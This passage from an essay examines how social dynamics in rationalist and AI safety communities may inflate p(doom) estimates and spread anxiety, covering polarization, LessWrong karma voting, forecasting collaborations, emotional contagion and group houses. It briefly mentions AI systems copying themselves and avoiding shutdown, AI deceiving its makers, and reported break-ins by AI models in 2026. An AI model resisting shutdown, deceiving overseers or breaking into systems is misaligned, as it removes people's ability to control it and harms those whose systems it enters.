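Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at Soares's Harvard talk may show a trace of this effect. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29. The median answer rose from "40–60%" to "60–80%". But the audience was mostly listening to two people on a stage, so new arguments could explain the rise without any influence from other audience members.

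Daniel Isenberg compared the two explanations in a 1986 review of 33 results from 21 articles. On average, measures of persuasive argument correlated at about 0.75 with the shift in opinion, and measures of social comparison at about 0.44. He concluded that both play a part and that arguments usually matter more.

Whether a rise in a newcomer's estimate counts as excess depends on its cause. A rise caused by sound arguments they had not heard before is not excess, even if they heard them at a party. If the newcomer is instead adjusting to other people's positions, the rise is excess unless those positions count as independent testimony. Isenberg's averages, however, come mostly from small groups of strangers, who have less reason to care about one another's approval than housemates do.

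### Votes, front pages and reputations

When people talk in person, they hear whatever the others think to mention, but what they see on LessWrong depends partly on votes. Each post and comment has a score called karma, and posts with more karma stay prominent for longer. A user's karma is the total earned from what they have written, and it determines how much their votes count.

LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the weights. An ordinary vote is worth one point from a new user and two from someone with 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote:

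| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

When votes are weighted by karma, two people with 25,000 karma can cancel the upvotes of 20 new users on a post arguing that AI is unlikely to kill anyone. In *Poll*, Howard (2025) worried that under a similar system on the Effective Altruism Forum, people with the dominant views would upvote each other, gain voting power from it and then push dissenting posts further down. Supporters of weighted voting answer that without it, whichever crowd arrived when a post became popular would decide its score. That is a real advantage, but weighting leaves most of the influence with people who liked the forum enough to stay.

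LessWrong's software and staff also affect what people see. The site long ranked its front page by karma and age, using a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a later change, in which half the posts came from that ranking and half from an engine that recommended posts based on what each user had clicked on, read and voted on. In an early trial the engine raised clicks by 20 to 30%, but the team found that it did this by showing users the most clickbait-like posts on the site. Votes didn't help filter these out, because people voted on them at least as much as on newer posts. The team then required half of the engine's recommendations to be posts more than a year old.

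A reader who keeps opening gloomy posts could presumably get more of them from such an engine. But the team had already raised the ordinary ranking of posts about rationality and about how the world works, because AI seemed about to crowd out everything else. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025. One team member has said that they favour new authors and fresh perspectives when choosing, though not strongly.

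Users with more than 2,000 karma, the site's reputation score, can also moderate the comments under their own front-page posts, and the site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can write. Neither rule depends on a user's views on AI, but a newcomer who starts with a clumsy argument for optimism may get so many downvotes that the limit soon keeps them from replying to the people correcting them.

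Early reactions may also matter. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly selected comments on a news site one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), they reported that these comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users offset them. *LW anchoring experiment* describes an informal attempt to test whether mindless positive or negative first comments affected articles' scores on LessWrong. The apparent effect was medium to large, but the data fitted the statistical assumptions so badly that there may have been no effect.

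In 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement score to comments. Readers can now upvote a comment as worth reading while marking that they disagree with it. The agreement score affects neither the author's karma nor the comment's visibility. Used as intended, this should help with the problem of missing arguments, since a good objection can stay near the top of a thread even if most readers reject it. But the score also shows newcomers what the group believes, which is the information that social comparison requires. One well-known contributor said that a row of negative agreement scores felt like being told he did not belong, and that it might drive him off the site. Posts did not get an agreement score when comments did, so a post's karma can still reflect both its quality and how many readers share its conclusion.

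A search found no study of whether pessimistic posts about AI score higher than optimistic ones, though this should be easy to measure. The nearest data come from *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* (Dubach, 2026), which used language models to rate the tone of 32,000 posts and found that 65% were negative and that these outperformed the rest. Negative tone is a poor stand-in for pessimism about AI, because a scathing attack on the case for doom would also count as negative.

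Individual posts suggest that LessWrong users upvote good arguments on both sides. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. Within weeks Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, replied with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", in which he accepted many of the dangers but rejected much of Yudkowsky's certainty. Both are among the highest-scoring posts in the forum's history. That same year, two researchers offered to bet against people who expected powerful AI soon, and their post earned far more karma than the posts around it. These are memorable cases, however, and may not be typical.

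### The supply of arguments

Readers can only vote on arguments that somebody has written down. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that a small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI would be catastrophic, while no community had put comparable effort into finding arguments against this. Even a person who read everything and judged it fairly would then come away too worried. In Priya's example, five of the six counterarguments would be missing because nobody had worked them out.

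Sempere quoted a fellow forecaster who compared the debate over AI risk to Christian theology. Christianity has far more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so anyone who looks into the debate will find that the defenders have an answer to everything. AI risk may attract specialists in a similar way. Someone who initially thinks the danger is less than one in a million will not spend a career explaining why, so their objection is never developed in detail.

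Some advocates Sempere had met noticed that each new sceptic had their own reason for rejecting the case, so the advocates could persuade people only by talking to them individually. An advocate has heard dozens of objections and has a reply to each, but the sceptics meet the advocate separately and never combine their objections. Objections that seem answerable one at a time might look much stronger together.

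Sempere also described how a community can stop considering an argument it already knows. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had broken the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities, which tends to give a fairly low result. Nate Soares replied that this approach is biased. Sempere thought Soares might be right and wanted to give each view some weight, but felt pressure from the people around him to treat the matter as settled. He also found it suspicious that people so often raised their estimates after moving to the Bay Area.

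Sempere still took the danger seriously, and his own estimate was around 10%. He admitted that he was largely reacting to views he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. The forecaster he quoted pointed out that selection does not prove a view false. Defenders of evolution, for example, are right, and they too have compiled long lists of answers to creationists.

The supply of arguments has become less lopsided since Sempere wrote. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking about AI, and most of the six winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many in the field believed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI companies and their investors also have a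 financial interest in the claim that their products are safe. Some LessWrong users still say they want more good criticism but can't find it. This may be for the reason Sempere gives, or because the sceptical case is weak.

### Discussions that do not polarize

Since the 1990s the political scientist James Fishkin has organised deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups with trained moderators and questions experts from different sides. In one American event, according to Colorado Politics (2026), Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had believed that such immigrants paid no taxes and committed a lot of crime, and they heard evidence against both beliefs in the discussion. Sunstein (2000), who had done much to publicise group polarization, accepted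 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the setting, especially the briefings with claims from each side.

People can also avoid polarizing without hearing from the other side, at least on questions with a factual answer. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola put Democrats and Republicans into separate online networks. Participants estimated politically sensitive figures, then revised their estimates after seeing the average from a few others in their own party. Both parties' estimates became more accurate and moved closer together. People with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth.

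Participants in that experiment saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment on reading a graph of Arctic sea ice, Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola found that mixed groups of liberals and conservatives learned from each other, but that displaying the parties' logos prevented this. People who hear a p(doom) usually have a similar cue, because they know whether the speaker works at MIRI or for a company that sells AI. It is also unclear whether better-informed people hold their estimates more firmly when nobody can check the answer.

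The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most relevant test when it paired people concerned about AI with sceptics in 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks both groups read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

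| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. Many participants said that even the small changes they made were not due to arguments they had heard during the project. A larger tournament gave much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side moved the other materially.

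Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought AI was roughly 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

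Readers drew different lessons from these results. One argued that an elaborate argument's failure to persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that it isn't good enough, particularly when its supporters would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Another thought the concerned side needs longer arguments simply because it is predicting something unprecedented.

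The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For both groups, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their views on AI risk. This may be the most telling result for the study of social influence, because the participants had already spent weeks on the arguments and still expected to learn a lot from their peers' conclusions.

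Small shifts in belief also occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked on joint projects with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Meeting opponents seems to do more to stop people from drifting further apart than to bring them together.

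### Conditions in these communities

Whether polarization raises or lowers the estimates of rationalists and AI safety researchers depends on which question they are discussing. If they are discussing whether AI will kill everyone, a group whose members say 20% leans towards no, so polarization should lower their estimates. The same group leans towards yes on whether AI is much more dangerous than most people think, so discussing that question should raise them. Newcomers will usually encounter the second question, because their new friends define themselves by having noticed a danger that the public overlooks. Estimates could fall in an office where everyone already agrees about that danger and spends lunch arguing about whether Yudkowsky's 99.5% is absurd.

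These communities meet several conditions for an upward shift. The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. Members identify strongly with the group, and much of what a newcomer reads was written by people who were already worried. Sunstein (2009) warns that when a group discredits outsiders' views, nothing interrupts its polarization as members keep talking. The forum post that recommends treating a p(doom) below 1% as a sign of ignorance is a mild example of such discrediting, although LessWrong users do read and argue with outside critics.

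These communities also differ from the groups in Colorado in ways that should reduce the effect. Their members admire people who find flaws in popular arguments, and a good rebuttal can make its author well known. Some prominent members are far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, including Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, put the risk at about 3% in a 2022 book. Katja Grace, who takes the danger seriously, published a long list of counterarguments the same year. One LessWrong reader who found Yudkowsky's case compelling said he had lowered his own estimate because people like these disagreed.

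A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's results, who knew academic philosophy, observed that philosophers learn not to trust persuasive arguments much because they are used to seeing them fail to win over the field. On LessWrong, clever arguments about large questions sometimes do produce a consensus. He suspected that this could make its users too optimistic about argument, and that they might agree partly because they have similar personalities.

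The effect should therefore vary widely between settings. It is probably weakest in a busy LessWrong thread, where objections appear under the post and strangers can join in. A reading group of eight newcomers led by someone who works in AI safety is more like the Colorado Springs discussion groups, except that its members may be learning something. In conversations over dinner, optimists are mostly absent and nobody tracks which side's arguments have come up. No experiment has measured the shift in any of these settings.

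Organisers of introductory courses could weaken this effect, with almost no extra effort, by assigning the best sceptical essays alongside the usual readings. They could also invite a sceptic, which is better than asking a believer to play one. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups thought more originally when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The sceptic probably won't convert anybody, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project.

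New outside evidence may shift estimates more than any change to the discussions would. The sceptics in that project were seldom moved by theory, but said they would worry more if testers showed that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without such abilities appearing. Most of the project's short-term questions will have answers by 2030.

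## How distress spreads from person to person

Owen, the hypothetical newcomer, lived in a house where people talked gloomily about AI over dinner. He began to lie awake at night, though he still put his p(doom) at 2%. Double counting and polarization can't explain his sleeplessness, because they work by raising estimates and his never rose. Emotional contagion, the transfer of a mood or emotion from one person to another, is a more plausible explanation.

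### Mimicry, fear as information and shared attention

In the best-known theory, by Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues, emotional contagion starts with mimicry. According to *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale*, we automatically copy the facial expressions, voices and postures of the people we are with. This copying then affects how we feel, and we end up in a similar mood. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* doesn't count copying alone as contagion, so a yawn that spreads around a dinner table wouldn't qualify.

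There is little direct evidence that anxiety spreads through copying. Parkinson and Simons note in *Worry Spreads* that few researchers have tested the theory on anxiety, and that studies of other emotions seldom show that copying passes the feeling on. They give more weight to what they call social appraisal, in which we treat another person's fear as information about danger.

In a classic 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, simulated smoke seeped into a waiting room. People reacted more slowly when others were present, especially if the others were actors told to stay impassive. Each person apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. In a more recent study with a similar set-up, groups with more anxious members tended to react sooner. In a real fire, people would have been safer following the anxious members than the calm ones.

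Parkinson and Simons also looked for social appraisal in daily life. For *Affecting others*, 41 people kept diaries for three weeks about decisions that involved someone else. They felt more anxious about a decision when the other person seemed anxious, partly because the decision then seemed riskier and more important. Those judgements did not explain the whole effect, so some anxiety may have spread more directly. But both people were facing the same decision, so the decision itself may have worried them both.

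A person's fear is good evidence of danger only if they can tell safe things from dangerous ones. *Anxious behaviour in a demonstrator affects observational learning* points out that very anxious people tend to react fearfully to both. If one of Owen's housemates also panics about food poisoning and aeroplanes, Owen can reasonably treat that housemate's fear of AI as weaker evidence. Parkinson and Simons expect people to make this sort of allowance more when they stop to think than when they react immediately.

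Owen may also be worried about his housemates rather than about AI. Parkinson and Simons call this empathic worry, and they use a separate term, interpersonal meta-worry, for worrying about someone else's worry. Empathic worry would explain how he can lose sleep over a risk he considers small, because he can be upset that a housemate expects the end of the world even if he doesn't expect it himself.

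People may feel an emotion more strongly when they know that members of their group are attending to the same thing. *Feeling more together* (Shteynberg, Hirsch and colleagues, 2014) reported that this shared attention made frightening material more frightening, sad material sadder and happy material happier, and that emotional contagion did not explain the result. Later findings have been mixed, and *Behavioral and EEG Measures Show no Amplifying Effects of Shared Attention* found no improvement in attention or memory.

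Researchers may disagree partly because they ask different questions. In *The Influence of Shared Attention and Friendship on Emotional Processing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed images to 39 pairs of students, who sat on either side of a screen and could not talk. Students rated their own feelings more positively when they believed their partner was seeing the same image, and the effect was stronger for friends than for strangers. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who looked at something unpleasant together felt better but judged the thing itself to be worse.

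If that pattern applied to AI, reading a frightening scenario with friends could make the scenario seem more frightening but leave the reader less miserable. But the students saw each image for two seconds, and nobody knows whether the comfort would last through a year of conversations about extinction.

### Emotion spreading online

Many newcomers first meet fearful people on LessWrong or social media, where they can't see facial expressions to copy. In the largest test of whether text alone can spread emotion, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered which posts 689,003 Facebook users saw for one week in January 2012. For some users, Facebook hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid a share that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. A program then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

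| Posts Facebook hid | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

All four changes went in the direction that contagion predicts, but they were tiny. The largest was a drop of one positive word per thousand, or about one every 25 posts, which is a standardized effect size of 0.02. A randomly chosen user from the group shown fewer positive posts would be less positive than one from its control group about 50.6% of the time.

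Kramer and colleagues thought that even such a small effect mattered on a network as large as Facebook. According to HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni replied that talk of manipulation was overblown because the effect was so small. Another problem is that the program counted words rather than measuring moods. People who write more cheerfully when their friends do may only be matching their tone. A word counter can also score "not happy" as positive.

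The study is better known for the ethical concerns it raised. Facebook treated agreement to its general terms of use as consent, and the users did not know they were in an experiment. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma wrote for the journal that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

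Other researchers studied emotional contagion without manipulating anyone. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rainfall made people's Facebook posts more negative and also affected the posts of their friends in cities where it was dry. Rain in one city is unlikely to directly affect the mood of people in another, so the mood probably spread through the posts. Each extra negative post led friends to write about 1.3 more negative posts, and each extra positive post led them to write about 1.75 more positive ones. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, found that Twitter users had typically seen slightly more negative posts than usual before writing a negative post, and slightly more positive posts than usual before writing a positive one.

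*Digital emotional regulation paradox*, from 2025, calls online contagion a robust phenomenon that researchers have replicated on several platforms. That seems fair as a claim about what people write, but it's much less certain that reading other people's posts causes lasting anxiety.

Readers may also overestimate how upset a writer is. For *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks* (2023), William Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a political post, then showed the posts to other people, who thought the writers had been angrier than they reported. If the same is true of fear, a newcomer to LessWrong may think its users are more frightened than they are. The posts hidden in the Facebook experiment were mostly about ordinary life, whereas a post about doom gives readers reasons to be afraid as well as an example of someone who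 is.

### Co-rumination

Close friends can affect each other far more than a news feed does. Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002). Co-rumination means repeatedly discussing the same problems with a friend, speculating about their causes and consequences, and dwelling on bad feelings. Among 608 schoolchildren, those who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Girls did it more than boys.

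A single survey could not show whether co-rumination or distress came first, so Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed 813 children for six months in a study published in 2007. Boys and girls who co-ruminated more at the start saw their friendships improve, but only the girls became more anxious and depressed. Children who were already anxious or depressed also went on to co-ruminate more. Rebecca Schwartz-Mette and Rose later studied pairs of friends and reported in 2012 that co-rumination helped to explain how one friend's symptoms could lead to the other's.

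Co-rumination is easy to mistake for good support because it brings friends closer. Parkinson and Simons suggest that each friend may worry about the other's worries as well as their own. Taking a friend's side may also confirm the friend's view that the problem is terrible.

Rose studied schoolchildren, who mostly talk about friends, families and each other, whereas rationalists are adults and mostly men. If the difference between boys and girls persists into adulthood, many rationalists could be less vulnerable than Rose's averages imply. But there is some evidence from adults at work. Justin Boren's *The Relationships Between Co-Rumination, Social Support, Stress, and Burnout Among Working Adults* (2014) found that support from colleagues was associated with less stress and burnout, but that co-rumination offset some of this benefit.

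AI catastrophe seems unusually easy to co-ruminate about, because friends who fear extinction can't solve the problem themselves and there is always a new model or an alarming post to discuss. By contrast, friends who talk too much about a bad boss will run out of material when one of them changes jobs. For AI safety researchers, speculating about causes and consequences is also part of the job, so a late-night conversation about how an AI might deceive its makers could be co-rumination even if it closely resembles a useful one they had at work.

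### Alarming news

People who repeatedly see news of a disaster can be severely distressed even if they were nowhere near it. For *Media's Role in Broadcasting Acute Stress Following the Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014), E. Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the bombing of April 2013. People who had followed coverage for six or more hours a day in the week after the bombing reported more symptoms of acute stress than people who were directly exposed to the attack. They were also about nine times as likely to report high stress as people who had followed coverage for less than an hour a day.

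Holman and her colleagues controlled for respondents' earlier mental health, but some people may have watched more coverage because the bombing had badly shaken them. A follow-up suggests that coverage and distress each increase the other. In *Media Exposure to Mass Violence Events Can Fuel a Cycle of Distress* (2019), Rebecca Thompson and colleagues tracked 4,165 people for three years. Those who followed more coverage of the bombing had more stress symptoms six months later and worried more about future attacks two years later. When a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, people who had worried more also followed more of that coverage, and were then more distressed by it.

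Experiments can separate the causes because the researcher chooses who watches what. In a study published in 1997, Wendy Johnston and Graham Davey showed 30 people a 14-minute news bulletin edited to be negative, neutral or positive. People who saw the negative version became sadder and more anxious. They also took a more catastrophic view of personal worries unrelated to the news. The study was very small and measured only immediate reactions, so it shows that bad news can cause distress but not that the effect lasts for months.

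An anxious newcomer who checks LessWrong every hour could be in the cycle Thompson describes. Nobody has tested whether the cycle occurs with writing about AI, which usually consists of arguments about the future rather than footage of injured people, and so may be easier to bear. But news about AI doesn't die down after a few weeks, as coverage of a bombing does.

### Alarm as a sign of commitment

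Some members say that people around them treat fear as the proper response to AI risk. In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, published *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, which attributes much extreme behaviour in and around these communities to the wish to fit in. A commenter applied the idea to mood, arguing that if a group's leaders seem distressed, members can show devotion by being distressed too. The commenter added that anxious people think poorly and fixate on what is wrong, and that someone who needs to stay distressed has a motive to find reasons why everything is bad.

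This would connect the two kinds of amplification, because a newcomer might first act worried to be taken seriously, then come to feel worried, and finally raise their p(doom) to match. The commenter also described how distress can spread without social pressure. If you regard Yudkowsky as an authority on AI, his distress is a reason to think things are bad, and you may come to feel some of it yourself.

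The commenter believed that various communities hold a view along the lines of "if you're not freaked out by what's happening, you're not taking things seriously enough". For example, the commenter thought a post by a well-known effective altruist came close to implying that people must feel upset before they will act, although its author had probably meant only to encourage action. The commenter had also faced a backlash for suggesting that climate change might not be an extinction risk.

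Someone replied to a commenter that corrupt leaders more often try to look calm and powerful than anxious. They then added that anyone who isn't freaked out by our civilization doesn't understand it, which is close to the attitude the commenter had described. The commenter objected that no situation has a single correct emotional reaction, and suggested the milder claim that most people's sense of security depends on false beliefs about how competent civilization is. The other person accepted this. The commenter also warned against the opposite mistake of reasoning your way out of ever being frightened.

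The exchange is short and between people who already had opinions about the community, so it can't show how common the attitude is. There are clear counterexamples. "Death with Dignity" itself advised against panic, and Matthew Gray, who is relaxed about expecting AI to kill him, sits on Lightcone's board. People may accept calm more readily from someone with a high p(doom) than from someone with a low one, whom they can suspect of not having understood the arguments.

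### Valentine's argument

In the 2025 post that compared talk of AI doom to an endlessly rising tone, Valentine suggested that such talk might come from a pain that many clever people carry from very early childhood, before they had words or a concept of other people. On this account, they can't recognise the pain as a memory, so it colours how the whole world looks to them. They notice a danger that may be real and describe it in the most horrifying terms they can, unconsciously hoping that someone will respond to the pain. Agreement that the danger is horrifying makes them feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it in even more horrifying terms.

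On this account, a group of such people would keep concluding that the situation was getting worse, whatever happened in AI. Valentine didn't insist on the details and allowed that none of this might be happening. The childhood part is speculation, and one reader thought it implausible that so many accomplished researchers had a trauma that distorted their judgement of AI and nothing else. But ordinary fear could also drive the loop. People could keep returning to the subject of doom because they mainly bond over shared fear, much as Rose's schoolchildren became closer by going over their problems.

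Valentine also criticised the community's long-standing strategy of frightening people into action, arguing that fear helps people escape a burning house within minutes, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear exhausts everyone without making them safer. Valentine, who joined the community in 2011, remembered an early sense of hope that nothing had replaced, and proposed that people pause and reconsider their focus on doom if things still felt much the same in 2028.

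Many replies were about the date. One reader said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected powerful AI between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would tell them little. Valentine answered that the community needed some observation that could distinguish "things look dire because they are getting worse" from "things look dire because we are frightened", and that waiting a decade would mean a lot of pointless suffering if fear turned out to be the cause. The break-ins by AI models that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 have made the two explanations harder to tell apart, because they would have worried calm people too.

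The most important reply was that showing the community is terrified would not show that AI is safe, because people can be terrified or calm whether or not the danger is real. Valentine agreed that this was true from an outside perspective, but argued that frightened people can't reliably assess the danger until they have dealt with their fear, just as someone having a panic attack in a burning building will struggle to find the exit.

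Under Bayes' rule, Valentine's theory could lower an estimate that a convincing case had raised, but not below where it started. Priya, the other invented newcomer, began at 2%. Suppose she put the chance of finding a case as strong as the one she read at 80% if AI is dangerous and 20% if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 4 would raise her estimate to about 7.5%. If she then learned that frightened people would very often produce a convincing case anyway, she might raise the 20% to 50%, which would reduce the ratio to 1.6 and her estimate to about 3%. If fear would have produced the same case every time, whether or not AI is dangerous, her estimate would return to 2%.

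### Evidence from members

A search found no published survey that measured distress among AI safety workers or LessWrong users and included its recruitment method. A reader of Valentine's post pointed out that measuring such distress would be fairly easy. Researchers could use a standard mood questionnaire or smartwatch heart-rate data to check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger. They would need to recruit from a full list of employees or users, because an open invitation to a survey about AI anxiety would mostly attract people who have it.

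So far, there are only individual accounts. The most recent is Marketplace's *At this San Francisco picnic, people share their AI anxieties* (2026). A couple of dozen people from AI companies, nonprofits and activist groups met in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss slowing AI down. Everyone the reporter spoke to felt a sense of urgency, and several were changing their careers or plans. An event like this naturally attracts people who already feel that way.

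One of them, the protest organiser Elliot Callender, said he now steps onto crossings while cars are still coming. He would accept a one in 100 million chance of being hit to save ten seconds, which he said would not be worth it if he had a lot more time left. His sums are consistent, because ten seconds divided by one in 100 million is a billion seconds, or about 32 years, so the trade makes sense only for someone who expects to live for less than that. If the risk really is that small, his behaviour follows from his estimate of how long he has left, even though it looks like panic. A survey that counted odd behaviour as distress would misclassify him.

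In 2025 two people described their moods in comments on Valentine's post. The mood of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, apparently followed his forecast. His timelines had shortened between 2020 and 2024, and he said it had been psychologically very nice to have them lengthen over the previous year. Another commenter, who had been working hard on world-saving projects since about 2015, said their spells of depression and burnout had little to do with timelines. They blamed their immediate working environment and their own psychological mistakes.

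A LessWrong user described spending nearly a year burned out after reading Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect doom, crying at night as they imagined losing everyone they loved. They said they had always been prone to dread and were no longer gripped by terror, though they still believed the arguments. They wrote the comment for anyone in the same state. Because the trigger was an essay rather than a group, contact with other people may have played no part in their distress.

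### When company and talk help

Frightened people often look for company, and it can calm them. In a 2006 study, James Coan and his colleagues put 16 married women in a brain scanner and warned them that they might receive an electric shock. The women's brains responded less to the threat while they held their husband's hand, even though he gave them no information about the shock and did nothing to make it less likely. Women in happier marriages benefited most, and a stranger's hand helped less.

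Valentine tells a similar story from a retreat around 2015. Valentine was explaining how humanity ignores its real problems when a facilitator said, roughly, that he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered a hug. Valentine cried and felt better, although the facilitator had no ideas for preventing a catastrophe.

Someone who holds the same beliefs alone may have nobody who responds like that. James Pennebaker and Kent Harber studied San Francisco Bay Area residents after the 1989 earthquake and described a stage, starting about two weeks later, when people still wanted to talk about the earthquake but no longer wanted to hear about it from others. Some wore T-shirts thanking others for not sharing their earthquake experiences. A newcomer whose family and old friends won't discuss AI could be stuck at that stage for years.

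There is evidence that this sort of silence is harmful. A 1996 study by Stephen Lepore and colleagues followed mothers who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome. It found that intrusive thoughts predicted later depression among those who felt unable to talk to the people around them, but were much less harmful to those who felt free to talk. Losing a child is far worse than reading about AI, but both involve thoughts that are hard to dismiss and that other people don't want to hear.

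Whether talking eases distress depends on the kind of conversation, though. In *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (2012), Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé had people watch an upsetting film and then discuss it. People felt less lonely but about as upset as before when listeners offered only sympathy, and less distressed when listeners helped them see the film differently. In a 2020 study of online chats by David Lee and colleagues, people who went over a bad experience in detail felt worse than people whose chat partner encouraged them to step back and consider the bigger picture.

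It is harder to think differently about extinction than about a film. A friend who tells Owen that everything will be fine may be wrong, and Owen may not believe it. But without settling whether AI is dangerous, the friend can point out that Owen has put the risk at 2% and is living as if it were 90%, or ask what exactly he pictures when he can't sleep. If Owen has been reading about AI until one in the morning, they can talk about that.

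Acting with other people may also help. For *Climate Change Anxiety and Mental Health* (2022), Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 students and young adults in the United States. Climate anxiety was less strongly linked to symptoms of depression among people who took part in collective action, such as joining a campaign group. There was no such difference for individual efforts such as recycling. People who were less depressed may have had more energy for campaigning. Dony Christie, who organised the San Francisco picnic, told Marketplace that he wanted to encourage a "skillful fear" that leads to skilful action.

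Nobody should have to talk about their fears, either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Mark Seery and colleagues invited more than 2,000 Americans to write down their thoughts and feelings about the attacks. They reported in 2008 that those who declined had fewer mental and physical symptoms over the next two years than those who accepted. They may have declined because they were less upset, but there was no sign that keeping quiet had hurt them. A group house that expects everyone to share their feelings about AI catastrophe could make things worse for a member who was coping well by thinking about something else.

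Friends can also misread what a frightened person wants. Parkinson and Simons point out that people sometimes express worry to warn others and sometimes to get comfort. A calm reply can upset someone who is trying to give a warning, because it suggests that the listener hasn't understood the danger, and they may then repeat the warning more forcefully. This could easily happen when a newcomer tells their parents about AI. In a group house, the opposite mistake is more likely. A newcomer who says that we are all going to die may be hoping for comfort, but housemates who take warnings about AI seriously may start discussing timelines instead.

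## Shared housing and small closed groups

Owen, the newcomer who lies awake at night, hears about AI doom from his housemates. Like many rationalists and AI safety researchers in the Bay Area, he lives in a group house, where several unrelated adults from the same community share a home. Most have ordinary reasons for living this way, such as very high rents, not knowing anyone else in the city, or enjoying the company of people who like the same conversations. But a shared home could also spread fear more effectively than a forum or an office, because housemates talk more often and have more to lose by disagreeing.

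### What living together could add

A newcomer who goes to a two-hour reading group every week spends about 100 hours a year there, compared with about 730 hours for two hours a day with housemates. Even if only a tenth of the time with housemates is conversation about AI, that adds 73 hours a year to whatever they hear at work.

More frequent talk also speeds up repeated averaging. In the earlier example, Priya's group included a pessimist who never budged, and ten rounds of comparing estimates took the group from 7.5% to about 64%. A club that meets monthly would need most of a year for ten rounds, while housemates could finish them over two weeks of dinners, though real people would probably stop listening to the pessimist well before then.

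AI safety researchers who live together can't escape upsetting conversations about AI catastrophe by closing LessWrong or going home from the office. They have to ask their housemates to change the subject, which is awkward if the housemates think it is the most important subject in the world.

Evenings at home with housemates also replace evenings with other people. Brennan points out that if you introduce someone to four people who already believe something, and keep that person away from critics, everyone will seem to agree.

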